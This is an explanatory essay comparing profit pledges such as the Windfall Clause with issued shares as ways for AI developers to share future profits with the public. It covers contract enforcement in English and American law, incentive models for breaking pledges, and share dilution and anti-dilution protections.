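# Giving the public shares in AI companies now or promising a share of future profits

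## How does a promised share of profits differ from an issued share?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence may come to earn a large part of the world's income, and most of that income would go to their owners. A developer that wants the public to gain as well has two broad options. It can make a profit pledge, which is a promise to pay out part of its future profits, or it can give the public shares in the company now. The two can look much alike when announced, but they differ in what the public could do years later if the developer no longer wished to pay. This difference matters most if the developer has by then come to dominate the economy or to sway the government and the courts.

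### Companies, shares and directors

A company is a legal person that owns its buildings, computers and bank accounts and owes its own debts. Its shareholders own issued shares, which are units of ownership in the company as a whole, but they don't own its property directly. An ordinary share usually carries one vote at shareholder meetings and an equal part of any dividend (a payment of profit to shareholders) and of whatever remains if the company closes and pays its debts. Someone who holds 5 million of a company's 100 million issued shares has a 5% stake.

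Shareholders elect a board of directors, which either runs the company or chooses the executives who do. The board decides how much profit to reinvest, whether to pay a dividend and whether to issue new shares. The charter, the founding document that the company files with the state, limits those powers. It sets how many shares the board may issue, what classes of share there are and how many votes each class carries. In Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, changing the charter normally requires both a board proposal and a shareholder vote.

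### Contract and property

A binding promise to pay creates a contract claim. If a developer promises a public fund $1 billion and then doesn't pay, the fund has to go to court, prove that the promise was binding and that its conditions were met, win a judgment, and then collect. Until then, the company can use the money.

Now suppose the developer issued 5 million shares to the fund a year ago, and the fund is listed in the company's register of shareholders. If the directors come to regret the gift, they need a legal ground for undoing it. The main thing an issued share adds is that it shifts the burden of acting from the fund to the directors.

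A promise has some advantages over a share. It can fix an amount and a date, which an ordinary share does not, and a company has to allow for what it owes before it pays its shareholders anything. A share is also an entry in a register rather than an object the holder physically possesses, and its worth depends on company law and the courts that apply it.

### The Windfall Clause

The standard profit pledge in discussions of AI is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign it well before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, binding itself to give away part of them if they ever arrived. It would sign with a "distributor", which would receive the money and spend it for the benefit of humanity broadly. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would be an ordinary binding contract if the distributor promised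 something in return, such as publicising the company's gifts. They think American courts would enforce it even without such a promise, because those courts have traditionally favoured pledges to charities.

The trigger is set as a share of world output, so it rises in dollar terms as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with bands that work like income tax bands and apply to a company's yearly profit before tax. The figures below convert those bands to dollars using 2025 world output, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts at $118.2 trillion in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

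| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars, at 2025 output | Part of the profit in that band that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profit equaled 2% of world output, about $2.36 trillion, would owe nothing on the lowest band, $10.6 billion on the next and $236 billion on the part above 1% of world output. It would owe about $247 billion in total, or roughly a tenth of its profit.

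No company is near that level. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that in 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output and only the oil company Saudi Aramco passed 0.1%. Because of AI, at least one more company has since passed 0.1%. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) reported a profit before tax of $141.5 billion for the year to 25 January 2026, about 0.12% of world output. Under these bands it would have owed about $233 million, or roughly one dollar in every 600 of its profit.

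The profit bands that trigger large payments are deliberately remote, so that signing the clause costs a company little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060 and owing $488 billion a year from then on, for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost of that commitment in 2019 was about $649 million. That sum is also a fair first estimate of what the commitment would have been worth to the public, in money terms, on the day of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that some of the benefits, such as avoiding an entrenched concentration of wealth and power, are not money and should not be discounted at an investor's rate. They also compare the clause with a public fund that acquires shares in AI companies immediately, and they acknowledge that the fund has one advantage. A company that has had a public shareholder from the start is used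 to the arrangement, whereas a company nearing windfall profits may resist a pledge that is about to cost it money for the first time.

### Five steps from promise to property

Several instruments lie between a bare promise and a delivered share. They differ in how much is in place on day one and how much the holder still needs from the company. For example, a developer might want a public fund to end up with 5 million of its shares, or with money of similar value.

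Under a profit pledge, the fund starts with only a signed contract. Every year, the company must draw up its accounts, accept that its profits have passed the trigger, and send the money.

A contingent security is a tradable or registered claim that pays money or shares only if a stated event occurs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest one kind as a variant of their clause: a bond that the company gives to a nonprofit, which can convert it into shares only once the company earns windfall profits. The fund owns the security from day one and may be able to sell it, but the shares do not exist until the event happens and the company recognises this and issues them.

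A warrant needs no such event, because the fund chooses when to use it within the warrant's lifetime. It is a right, granted by the company itself, to buy its shares later at a price fixed now. If a warrant covers 5 million shares at $10 each and the shares later trade at $200, the fund pays $50 million for shares worth $1 billion. The company still has to take the payment and issue the shares. Executive stock options work in much the same way, and their value can change enormously. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who received a large block of options in 2005, a year in which one valuation put the whole company at $100 million. He used them in 2012 and 2013, for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax.

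In an escrow arrangement, the company issues the shares at the start and places them with a third party, such as a bank, which must release them to the fund once stated conditions are met. The fund then depends mainly on the bank. It depends on the company only where the conditions require the company to act, for instance if the directors must certify a profit figure before the bank may release the shares.

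With an issued share, the fund is in the shareholder register from day one and needs nothing more from the company to be an owner.

This order ranks the arrangements by how fully the public already owns them, not by how much they might pay. A company that kept a pledge of 20% of its profits above some threshold could easily pay out more than a fund would ever receive from a 1% stake.

### Why a share is not yet an income

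An ordinary share carries no right to a dividend on any date. The board decides whether to pay one, and the company owes the money only once the board declares the dividend. Until then the profit belongs to the company, however large it is.

A shareholder can receive much less cash than its share of a company's profit. In the year to January 2026, NVIDIA made $120.1 billion after tax and paid $974 million in dividends, less than 1% of its profit. It spent another $40.1 billion buying back its own shares from holders who wished to sell. Holders who kept their shares received no cash from these buybacks, though their stakes grew slightly because fewer shares remained. A public fund that held 1% of NVIDIA throughout that year and sold nothing would have received just under $10 million, while 1% of the profit was $1.2 billion.

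The other $1.19 billion would have gone partly into the company's growth and partly into buybacks, both of which tend to raise the value of the fund's shares. A fund can turn that added value into cash by selling some of its shares, but if its rules forbid selling, it has to wait for the board to declare a dividend.

A company's board can change how much it pays shareholders. NVIDIA's quarterly dividend was 1 cent a share in the spring of 2026. The dividend due in December 2026 was 25 cents, as Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That comes to about $6 billion, compared with a profit of $65.3 billion for the latest quarter. The directors raised the dividend without shareholders gaining any new right to it, and they could as easily lower it.

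### Two kinds of dominance

Most companies keep most of their promises without a lawsuit, because breaking them drives away investors and staff and makes regulators less patient. O'Keefe and colleagues base much of their case for signing the Windfall Clause on similar pressures. They argue that a signatory would earn goodwill, face less risk of hostile regulation and recruit more easily. They cite one study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one.

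A firm is economically dominant when it no longer depends on outside investors, workers or rivals' restraint. A developer that funds its growth from its own profits, and whose AI systems do most of its work, has little to fear from unhappy investors or engineers. If the courts still work, a fund with a contract claim can sue and win. But it may have to sue for each thing the company used to do willingly, and instruments closer to a promise require the company to do more of these things. A shareholder keeps the shares without suing, but the dividend is less safe, because a company that will never again need to sell shares has lost one of the ordinary reasons for paying dividends.

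A firm is politically dominant when it, or a government allied with it, can shape the laws and courts that bind it. This threatens both contract and property, because a judge who will not rule against the developer will neither order it to honour a pledge nor restore shares it has struck from the register. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that any company owing large sums under their clause would by definition be among the most powerful actors in the world, and that the ways it might escape include bribing, threatening or manipulating lawmakers, judges and witnesses. Property probably still keeps some advantage, because the developer can break a pledge by doing nothing, whereas removing a shareholder requires someone to pass a law, alter a register or improperly influence a court, and other shareholders may object to the precedent.

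Either kind of dominance can exist without the other. A firm may dominate its market in a country with independent judges, and a government may cancel the public's shares in a developer that still depends heavily on private investors.

### Four questions for any claim

A claim on a developer can fail in more than one way, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every instrument. These are roughly the answers under ordinary law for the two ends of the range.

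| Question | Profit pledge | Issued share |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create competing claims? | The company, for example by borrowing: interest lowers the profit that the pledge measures | The board, by issuing more shares within the charter's limit, or by borrowing, since lenders rank ahead of shareholders |
| Who decides on payment? | A formula decides, but the company draws up the accounts that go into it | The board, which may pay nothing |
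| Who can change the terms? | The company and the distributor, if both agree | The board and a majority of votes, unless the charter gives the holder's class of shares a veto |
| Who enforces the claim? | The distributor, by suing for payment | The shareholder, by suing the company or its directors |

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would prefer a rival that had signed no such clause, so they consider a version that pays in shares or options instead of cash. The company could then issue new preferred shares, whose holders would take windfall profits ahead of the public's beneficiaries. Paying those holders first would make it easier to raise money but would weaken the public's claim, a tradeoff O'Keefe and colleagues accept deliberately.

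Better drafting can address competing claims, payment and terms more effectively, but enforcement depends on people outside the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a stable record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They also suggest giving the distributor an ownership stake in the company that signed, which would back the promise with a share.

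## Why might a powerful firm break a promise to share profits?

A developer that owes money under a profit pledge can pay, or it can refuse and accept the consequences. Let W be the amount it owes. Let p be the chance that a court rules against the firm and someone manages to enforce the judgment, and D the damages the firm would then pay. Let R be everything else it would lose by refusing, such as customers' goodwill and access to investors' money. A firm that cares only about money keeps its promise only if:

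W < pD + R

The left side is the cost of paying and the right side is the expected cost of refusing. Suppose the firm owes $100 billion and would have to pay the same amount if it lost in court. If p is 0.8 and R is $30 billion, refusing costs $110 billion on average, so the firm pays. If p is 0.3 and R is $5 billion, refusing costs only $35 billion on average, so the firm keeps the money.

Economic dominance lowers R, and political dominance lowers p. In this example either one is enough to change the outcome.

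| Position of the firm | p | R | Expected cost of refusing to pay $100 billion | Does it pay? | Largest debt it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dominant | 0.8 | $30 billion | $110 billion | Yes | $150 billion |
| Economically dominant | 0.8 | $5 billion | $85 billion | No | $25 billion |
| Politically dominant | 0.3 | $30 billion | $60 billion | No | $43 billion |
| Both | 0.3 | $5 billion | $35 billion | No | $7 billion |

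The last column comes from rearranging the inequality. When damages equal the debt, the firm pays only if W is less than R / (1 − p). The loss of goodwill must exceed the part of the debt that the courts are not expected to recover. If R is zero, the firm refuses whenever p is below 1.

Dominance also raises W, because the pledge is a share of profits. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative bands, a company earning 2% of world output would owe $247 billion a year, which is more than any firm in the table would pay.

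The model leaves out conscience. Executives may think the promise was right, and staff may insist on keeping it. But a pledge might come due decades after the company signed it, when other people are in charge, so it would be unwise to rely on conscience.

### Spending money to escape

A firm can also pay lawyers to lower p. If $100 billion is at stake, lowering p by one percentage point saves the firm $1 billion on average, so the firm gains if the lawyers cost less than that.

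In a 2020 critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion a year on getting out of the clause. The people drafting it today might have a budget of $10 million, which makes the ratio a million to one. In the "McLibel" case, two campaigners with about £30,000 defended themselves for years against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio below a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later held that the trial had been unfair. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether courts could handle a much larger imbalance.

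The $10 trillion figure assumes a clause that takes almost all of a firm's profit. Under the illustrative bands, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion at 2025 levels of world output, so it could not sensibly spend more than that on fighting the clause. The comparison also sets the cost of drafting the clause against the cost of fighting it years later, when the distributor could spend heavily too, as American states did in Leike's other example, their lawsuits against the tobacco companies. The companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion because their lawyers' pay depended on the result. Lawyers would presumably take a $2 trillion claim on similar terms. A commenter on the critique added that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the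 evidence, the outcome depends mostly on the facts and the judge.

Money alone therefore probably can't bring p close to zero while judges remain independent. But the legal term in the model also depends on D, and there is a separate argument that D would be too small.

### What would an English court award?

In 2022 John Bridge, then a law student, tested the Windfall Clause against the law of seven jurisdictions with English legal roots. English law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in England and companies elsewhere often choose English law for international contracts. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge concluded that damages would probably not compensate the distributor, that courts would often be unable to order the developer to perform, and that the clause might be unenforceable in practice.

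The distributor would bring the claim because it signed the contract, even though the public would miss out on the money. An English court tries to put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. Under a rule that goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), the claimant recovers only losses that both sides could have had in mind when they signed. If the developer has already reported windfall profits and simply doesn't pay, the loss meets this test because the contract was made to pay out those profits, and the damages (D) would be close to the windfall payment owed (W).

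The contract is harder to enforce if the developer breaks it before the profits arrive. A court normally values a loss as of the date of the breach. If the loss depends on events that haven't happened, the judge estimates their chances and ignores any chance that amounts to no more than "remote speculation". Suppose that the distributor would receive $100 billion if a windfall came, and that the developer's own engineers put the chance at 50%, which makes the promise worth $50 billion. A judge who puts the chance at 1% will award $1 billion, and one who thinks a windfall fanciful will award nothing. To change the judge's mind, the distributor needs technical evidence, most of which the developer holds. The distributor may do better if it first asks the court to order the developer to perform the contract, because courts sometimes then value the loss at a later date, when the profits may have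 appeared.

A court would avoid the valuation problem if it ordered the developer to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. English courts grant it at their discretion, typically when the claimant was promised something that money can't replace, such as land or shares in a private company. They are unlikely to grant it for a pledge of money, because damages are also money. They also won't grant it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, or where it would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent third party.

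Each of the proposed repairs has a weakness.

| Repair | What it would do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts named in advance | Values the loss in place of a sceptical judge | The developer will want sceptics on the panel, and it knows more than the experts do |
| A term in which both sides agree that a windfall is not speculative | Stops the developer from arguing the opposite in court | A court may strike it out as a penalty, meaning a burden out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest |
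| Something of value from the distributor in return | Makes an order to perform possible | The court may still think damages are enough |
| A term naming an order to perform as the main remedy | May sway an undecided judge or deter a breach | Courts do not let contracts dictate how they use their discretion |
| A promise of shares of a special class instead of money | Gives the court a reason to order delivery, since the distributor can't buy those shares elsewhere | The company may need its shareholders' consent to create them |

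The ban on penalties also matters for the model. If p were 0.8 and a firm feared only the courts, it would pay a $100 billion debt only if damages exceeded $125 billion. But ordinary contract damages are limited to the claimant's loss, and a term setting them much higher would risk being void.

Bridge also recommends stating the deal's purpose in its opening paragraphs, adding duties of good faith, and listing each forbidden act. The list is there because English judges are wary of such duties. Some lower courts read a duty of good faith as requiring both sides to be faithful to their common purpose, but the Court of Appeal confined one express duty of good faith to two parts of the contract.

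### The American answers

The parties could avoid some of these problems by choosing American law to govern the contract. American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts between businesses. They are also more willing than English courts to enforce a one-sided promise. Bridge points out that English law lets someone rely on such a promise only as a defence.

O'Keefe and colleagues, who wrote mainly about American law, considered several ways a company might try to escape a profit-sharing clause. It might book its profits in a subsidiary, so the clause should bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. It might try to pay the money out as dividends first, but it has to pay what it owes under the clause before any dividend. A shareholder might ask a Delaware court to block the payments as a misuse of company money. O'Keefe and colleagues think this challenge would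 fail, because the court would not cancel the rights of an innocent distributor, and because a challenger would normally have only three years after the clause was signed to sue, a period that would probably end long before any windfall.

These answers mostly concern whether the promise binds and whether the company can escape it, not how much a court would award. The American rule that enforces gift promises also lets the court limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a judge who finds the sum absurd could reduce it. Delaware law may help the distributor somewhat. Its courts can grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, when any award of damages would be speculative, so the uncertainty that shrinks damages could become an argument for making the company keep its promise. But they refuse to act on a mere fear of future harm, and a developer would describe a lost windfall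 that way.

One American solution is for the distributor to publicise the company's gifts in return for the promise. Bridge advises against this in England because, if many developers signed and advertised the fact, the competition regulator might treat the clauses as a joint arrangement to weaken competition, which would be void. Bridge thinks this is unlikely, and a token payment from the distributor would avoid the risk.

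### A breach before anyone can see the windfall

Neither body of law deals well with a case that commenter Will Greenman put to Bridge. A large shareholder in developer A believes that one of A's business units has a 30% chance of soon producing a windfall, but few others do. The shareholder persuades A to sell the unit to company B, which has signed no pledge. B pays in its own shares, which A gives to its shareholders as a dividend. If the windfall comes, A's old shareholders receive it through B, and A owes nothing on it.

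O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a company couldn't escape the clause through a simpler sale, in which the sellers own no part of the buyer. Suppose the AI is worth $9 trillion and the clause takes two thirds of the profit from it, leaving $3 trillion for shareholders. If the company sells the AI for $6 trillion, the clause takes two thirds of that too, leaving shareholders $2 trillion. A sensible board would therefore insist on the full value, and the public would get its share of the price. This reasoning fails in Greenman's case because the sellers also own part of the buyer, B. They can accept a low price because they recover the difference through their shares in B, and the low price keeps A's recorded profit below the trigger.

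The distributor could argue that A acted in bad faith or moved property out of a creditor's reach. It would then have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale, when investors thought it was worth little. English courts can undo a sale meant to defeat creditors, but only if the company received significantly less than it gave. They can also disregard a sham buyer set up to dodge an obligation, but that doesn't help the distributor if B is a real business. Greenman suggested fixing the damages in the contract, but an English court might strike out a very large sum as a penalty.

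The most practical defence is probably one of Bridge's forbidden acts. The contract could require the developer to give notice before it transfers any rights in its AI to another company in exchange for shares, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the deal. Someone would still have to recognise the important unit in time, and the developer will resist giving an outsider a say over its ordinary business.

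### Settling for less

A firm that doesn't want to pay in full can ask the distributor to change the terms instead of breaking its promise.

Suppose a lawsuit takes five years and both sides discount future money at 10% a year. In the last row of the table, the distributor's 30% chance of winning a $100 billion judgment in five years is worth about $19 billion today, so it should accept any offer above that. Refusing to pay and fighting the lawsuit would cost the firm about $24 billion, including $5 billion in lost goodwill, so both sides would gain from settling at, say, $20 billion. The public would then lose four fifths of what it was owed without the firm breaching the contract.

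Delay weakens the public's position even when the courts are reliable. At p = 0.8, the same five years cut the judgment's expected value from $80 billion to about $50 billion. The cost of refusing falls from $110 billion to $80 billion, so the firm that would have paid promptly in the first row now prefers to bargain. Courts often add interest to late payments, which narrows the gap, but a distributor with people waiting for the money may be more impatient than the company.

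A poor settlement might also reflect weak or corrupt management at the distributor. In the United States, usually only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and they have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a proposal from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the distributor's charter could give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose. This would discourage managers from settling for too little, but it wouldn't make the distributor's lawsuit against the firm any faster or more likely to succeed, so an honest manager should still take the $20 billion if the claim is worth $19 billion.

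### Would developers join, and would they stay?

Sharing profits would cost a firm money, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that developers could gain from a clause that binds all of them, because it would make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous.

The analysis starts from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each firm has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how much care to take, with more care slowing it down. The firm with the highest capability minus care wins, and the winner's level of care is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much firms dislike losing to a rival. At e = 0.5, a rival's victory is half as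 bad as a disaster. The more firms mind losing, the more safety they give up to win.

Under a Windfall Clause, the winner gives away a fraction of the prize. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms have less reason to cut corners. How much this burdens a firm depends on how it feels about where the money goes, which is measured by d. The scale runs from d = 0, where the firm values a donation as much as keeping the money, to d = 1, where it considers a donation as bad as a disaster.

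In the main example there are two firms, e is 0.5, and the highest possible capability is 2. Without a clause, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58 for each firm. If the winner must give away the whole prize, nobody gains by winning, so the winner takes full care and each firm receives 1 − d. Firms therefore do better by joining as long as d is below about 0.42. With five firms the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67, so firms would sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues' main finding about joining is that firms gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

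The result depends on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would want to leave once they learned how capable their rivals were. They find that firms often have even more reason to join at that stage, and conclude that an early pledge is credible. They accept that the leading firm would want to weaken a strong clause, but say it would still prefer that clause to none.

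The paper's own formulas don't support this for a firm with a large lead. A leader far enough ahead can take full safety precautions and still win, so the clause costs it money without making it any safer. In the two-firm example, a lead that large occurs 56% of the time. The losers would still want the clause, but only the leader would have to pay.

The firm also benefits from the clause during the race, when its rivals take greater care, but pays only after it has won. By then, the safety benefit no longer gives it a reason to pay, and its decision again depends on whether W is less than pD + R. The model assumes that the winner pays, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect the winner to refuse, the clause won't reassure them during the race, and much of the safety benefit disappears.

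### What an issued share changes

A fund that already owns shares doesn't have to make the firm pay, so it doesn't have to prove that a payment was triggered, and no judge has to guess the size of a windfall that hasn't happened. In Greenman's scheme, the fund would receive its portion of B's shares like every other shareholder in A.

The firm may still gain by acting against the fund, and the same inequality shows when. Suppose the fund's stake is worth $100 billion, and the board finds a way to shift half of that, $50 billion, to other shareholders. If p is 0.3, the damages would be $50 billion and R is $5 billion, the expected cost is 0.3 × $50 billion + $5 billion = $20 billion, which is less than the gain. Dominance makes both taking value from a shareholder and breaking a pledge more attractive.

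A share makes such a move harder. If the board cuts the dividend for everyone, its allies who own shares lose income too, so it needs a method that hurts the public but spares them. In many legal systems, a shareholder can also challenge directors who treat it unfairly. Bridge similarly suggested that share options might let the distributor bring a shareholder's claim if the developer overpaid its other shareholders for assets. These legal claims work only if courts will still rule against the company. They also do little against steps that company law allows, and it often allows a board to reduce the fund's percentage by issuing new shares to someone else.

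## How does dilution shrink an issued stake, and what prevents it?

A company dilutes a shareholder's stake when it issues new shares to others. If a public fund owns 100 of a company's 1,000 issued shares and the company issues 250 more to other people, the fund still has its 100 shares, but its stake falls from 10% to 8%. Most growing companies dilute their shareholders regularly, because they sell shares to raise money and give them to staff. Often this leaves nobody worse off, but a board can also use new shares to move wealth from one shareholder to another.

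### Who decides to issue new shares?

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's charter to state how many shares the company may issue, known as its authorised shares. If the charter authorises 1,250 shares and the company has issued 1,000, the directors can issue the other 250 without a shareholder vote.

The directors normally choose the price too. The Delaware Code lets them accept cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation", and their judgment of what that benefit is worth is conclusive unless there is actual fraud. If the shares have a par value, an amount stated in the charter, the company must receive at least that much. But par values are tiny, and the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the trade association of American venture capital firms, recommends a cent or less.

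Under Section 102(b)(3), existing shareholders have a pre-emptive right, meaning a right to buy part of a new share issue, only if the charter expressly grants one. A fund that accepts ordinary shares without negotiating over the charter will usually have no such right.

To issue more shares than the charter authorises, the board must ask shareholders to amend it. This normally takes a majority of all eligible votes, but for shares listed on a stock exchange, the Delaware Code requires only more votes for than against, unless the charter expressly requires more. If holders of 600 out of 1,000 shares vote, 301 votes are enough instead of 501. A fund with 100 votes can't block the change alone under either test, so it matters how many spare shares the charter authorises at the start. According to the NVCA, many venture capital investors refuse to authorise a significant number of spare shares,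 and some refuse to authorise any.

### When does dilution cost money?

Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion and has 1,000 shares, so each share is worth $1 billion. The public holds 100 of them, a 10% stake worth $100 billion. The developer then issues 250 new shares to other people. The public's stake falls to 8% whatever the price of the new shares, but the value of that stake depends on how much the developer receives for them.

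| Price of each new share | Money raised | Value of the company afterwards | Value of each share | Value of the public's 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (full price) | $250 billion | $1,250 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| $0.5 billion (half price) | $125 billion | $1,125 billion | $0.9 billion | $90 billion |
| Nothing (a gift to insiders) | $0 | $1,000 billion | $0.8 billion | $80 billion |

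If S is the number of old shares, N the number of new ones, v the value of a share beforehand and P the price of a new one, each old share loses:

N × (v − P) / (S + N)

At half price, that is 250 × $0.5 billion / 1,250 = $0.1 billion a share, or $10 billion for the public's 100 shares.

When the new shares sell at full price, the public loses some voting power but no money, because it owns a smaller part of a company that has $250 billion more in cash. The other two cases are value dilution, in which the $10 billion or $20 billion the public loses goes to whoever receives the new shares.

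Real cases are harder to classify. Staff who receive "free" shares may be accepting them in place of wages, in which case the company gets labor in return. A board that wants to enrich its allies can also describe a gift of shares as pay, and if the shares don't trade on a market, outsiders will struggle to show what they were worth.

### Eduardo Saverin's stake in Facebook

Facebook's early history includes a well-documented case of dilution at a price close to zero. Eduardo Saverin, a Harvard student, paid for the site's first servers and owned 30% of the company. Carlson (2012), in *How Mark Zuckerberg Booted His Co-Founder Out Of The Company*, reconstructed what happened next from emails, instant messages and people close to the company. By the summer of 2004, Mark Zuckerberg thought that Saverin was neglecting his work and holding up investment. Zuckerberg set up a new Delaware company,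 which bought the original Florida one. After Peter Thiel invested $500,000 for 9%, Saverin's stake had fallen to 24%.

On 31 October 2004 Saverin signed an agreement that gave him 3 million shares in the new company but handed his voting rights to Zuckerberg, who became the sole director. On 7 January 2005 the company issued another 9 million shares. Of these, Zuckerberg took 3.3 million, and his colleagues Sean Parker and Dustin Moskovitz received 2 million each.

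Zuckerberg proposed a price of half a cent a share in an email to a lawyer, which Gizmodo Australia reproduced, and suggested that the company pay the recipients bonuses to cover it. At that price, all 9 million shares would have cost $45,000. Zuckerberg also asked the lawyer how to reduce Saverin's stake to 10% without making it "painfully apparent" to him.

Carlson reports that Saverin's stake fell below 10%, but the share counts in the same article suggest about 14%. If his 3 million shares were 24% of the company, there were about 12.5 million shares in total before the new issue and 21.5 million after it. Other shares or options may explain the gap.

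The lawyer warned that Saverin might sue for breach of fiduciary duty because the grants diluted only him. This duty requires directors to act loyally towards the company and its shareholders. A shareholder can bring this claim without negotiating special protection, and a Delaware charter can't remove a director's liability for disloyalty. Saverin seems to have learned of the dilution only in April 2005. He and Facebook sued each other and later settled. In 2012 Carlson valued Saverin's holding at more than $4 billion, about 4% of the $100 billion at which investors then expected Facebook to list.

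Saverin ended up rich despite the dilution because a small part of Facebook became worth far more than the whole company had been in 2005. The lawsuit may also have helped, though the settlement doesn't show how much of his stake it restored. A public fund would have the same claim against disloyal directors, but a politically dominant developer could influence the courts that would hear it.

### The right to buy in proportion

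In the main example, a pre-emptive right would let the public keep its 10% stake by buying 10% of the new issue, or 25 of the 250 shares. At half price, it would pay $12.5 billion and end up with 125 shares worth $112.5 billion. Its gain on the new shares would equal its loss on the old ones.

The weakness is that the public needs $12.5 billion to accept the offer. A fund that owns shares but has no cash must let the offer lapse and lose $10 billion. It could recover up to the full $10 billion if its charter let it sell the right, because a buyer should pay up to that much to get 25 shares at $0.5 billion each that will be worth $0.9 billion each. The fund could also raise the $12.5 billion by selling or borrowing against its existing shares, if it is allowed to.

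A fund's lack of cash matters most when a company issues a very large number of new shares at a moderate discount. The discount is then big enough to reduce the value of the fund's stake, but the fund can't afford its portion of the new shares. At a very steep discount, a holder needs little cash to take part. At half a cent a share, Saverin could have bought 24% of the 9 million new Facebook shares for about $10,800. If the company sells shares at full price, a holder who doesn't buy any loses no money.

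Two common terms can also weaken this protection. Pre-emptive rights often exempt shares that the company grants to staff, and a gift to insiders could fall within that exemption. The NVCA's model charter also includes a sample "pay-to-play" clause, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred shares into ordinary ones if the investor doesn't put enough money into certain later share issues. A fund without cash would need to be exempt from any such clause, or it could lose its other protections as well as being diluted.

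### Adjusting the conversion price

Venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares that they can convert into ordinary ones. The number of ordinary shares they get for each preferred share is the price they originally paid for it divided by a "conversion price". The two prices normally start out equal, so each preferred share converts into one ordinary share. If the company later sells shares for less than the conversion price, an anti-dilution term lowers the conversion price, and the investor gets more ordinary shares when converting.

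The usual version is the weighted average, which Cal Startup Law Firm's *Anti-Dilution Provisions in VC Transactions* sets out as follows:

New conversion price = old conversion price × (prior shares + money raised / old conversion price) / (prior shares + new shares)

Suppose the public's 100 shares are preferred shares, each with an original price and a conversion price of $1 billion. After the half-price issue, the new conversion price is $1 billion × (1,000 + 125) / 1,250 = $0.9 billion. The public's shares now convert into 111.1 ordinary shares, which are 8.8% of the company and worth $99.1 billion, so the public recovers most of its $10 billion loss. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, distinguishes a broad-based formula, which counts shares reserved for existing options and warrants as prior shares, from a narrow-based formula, which leaves them out and produces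 a larger adjustment.

A "full ratchet" cuts the conversion price to the price of the new shares. Here, the conversion price would fall to $0.5 billion and the public would get 200 ordinary shares, worth $166.7 billion, far more than it had lost. The same cut would apply even if the company sold only one share at that price. If the company gave a share away, the formula would divide by zero. Chambers reports that investors obtain full ratchets only in very rare, distressed situations.

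Both methods compare the new share price with the price at which the holder came in, not with the shares' current value. This is a serious weakness when a company's value is rising fast. If the public had received its shares when they were worth $0.1 billion each, its conversion price would be $0.1 billion. The board could then sell 250 shares to its allies at $0.5 billion each, half their current value, without triggering any adjustment, and the public would lose the full $10 billion. The charter could use current value instead, but someone independent of the board would have to determine it.

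### A free top-up right

A top-up right is a right to receive enough new shares to keep a stake constant whenever the company issues shares to others. Unlike a pre-emptive right, it can be free. If s is the stake and N the number of shares that others receive, the holder gets:

s × N / (1 − s)

For a 10% stake and 250 new shares, the public needs 0.1 × 250 / 0.9 = 27.8 free shares. This is slightly more than 25 (10% of 250) because the free shares also increase the total. The public then holds 127.8 of 1,277.8 shares, which is 10%.

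The table compares the public's position under each method, with values shown after subtracting what the public paid. It assumes that the pre-emptive right covers all new shares and that the public has the cash to use it.

| Protection | New shares sold at full price | Sold at half price | Given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive right | 10%, $100 billion | 10%, $100 billion | 10%, $100 billion |
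| Weighted average, from a $1 billion conversion price | 8%, $100 billion | 8.8%, $99.1 billion | 9.8%, $98 billion |
| Full ratchet, from the same price | 8%, $100 billion | 14.8%, $166.7 billion | No defined answer |
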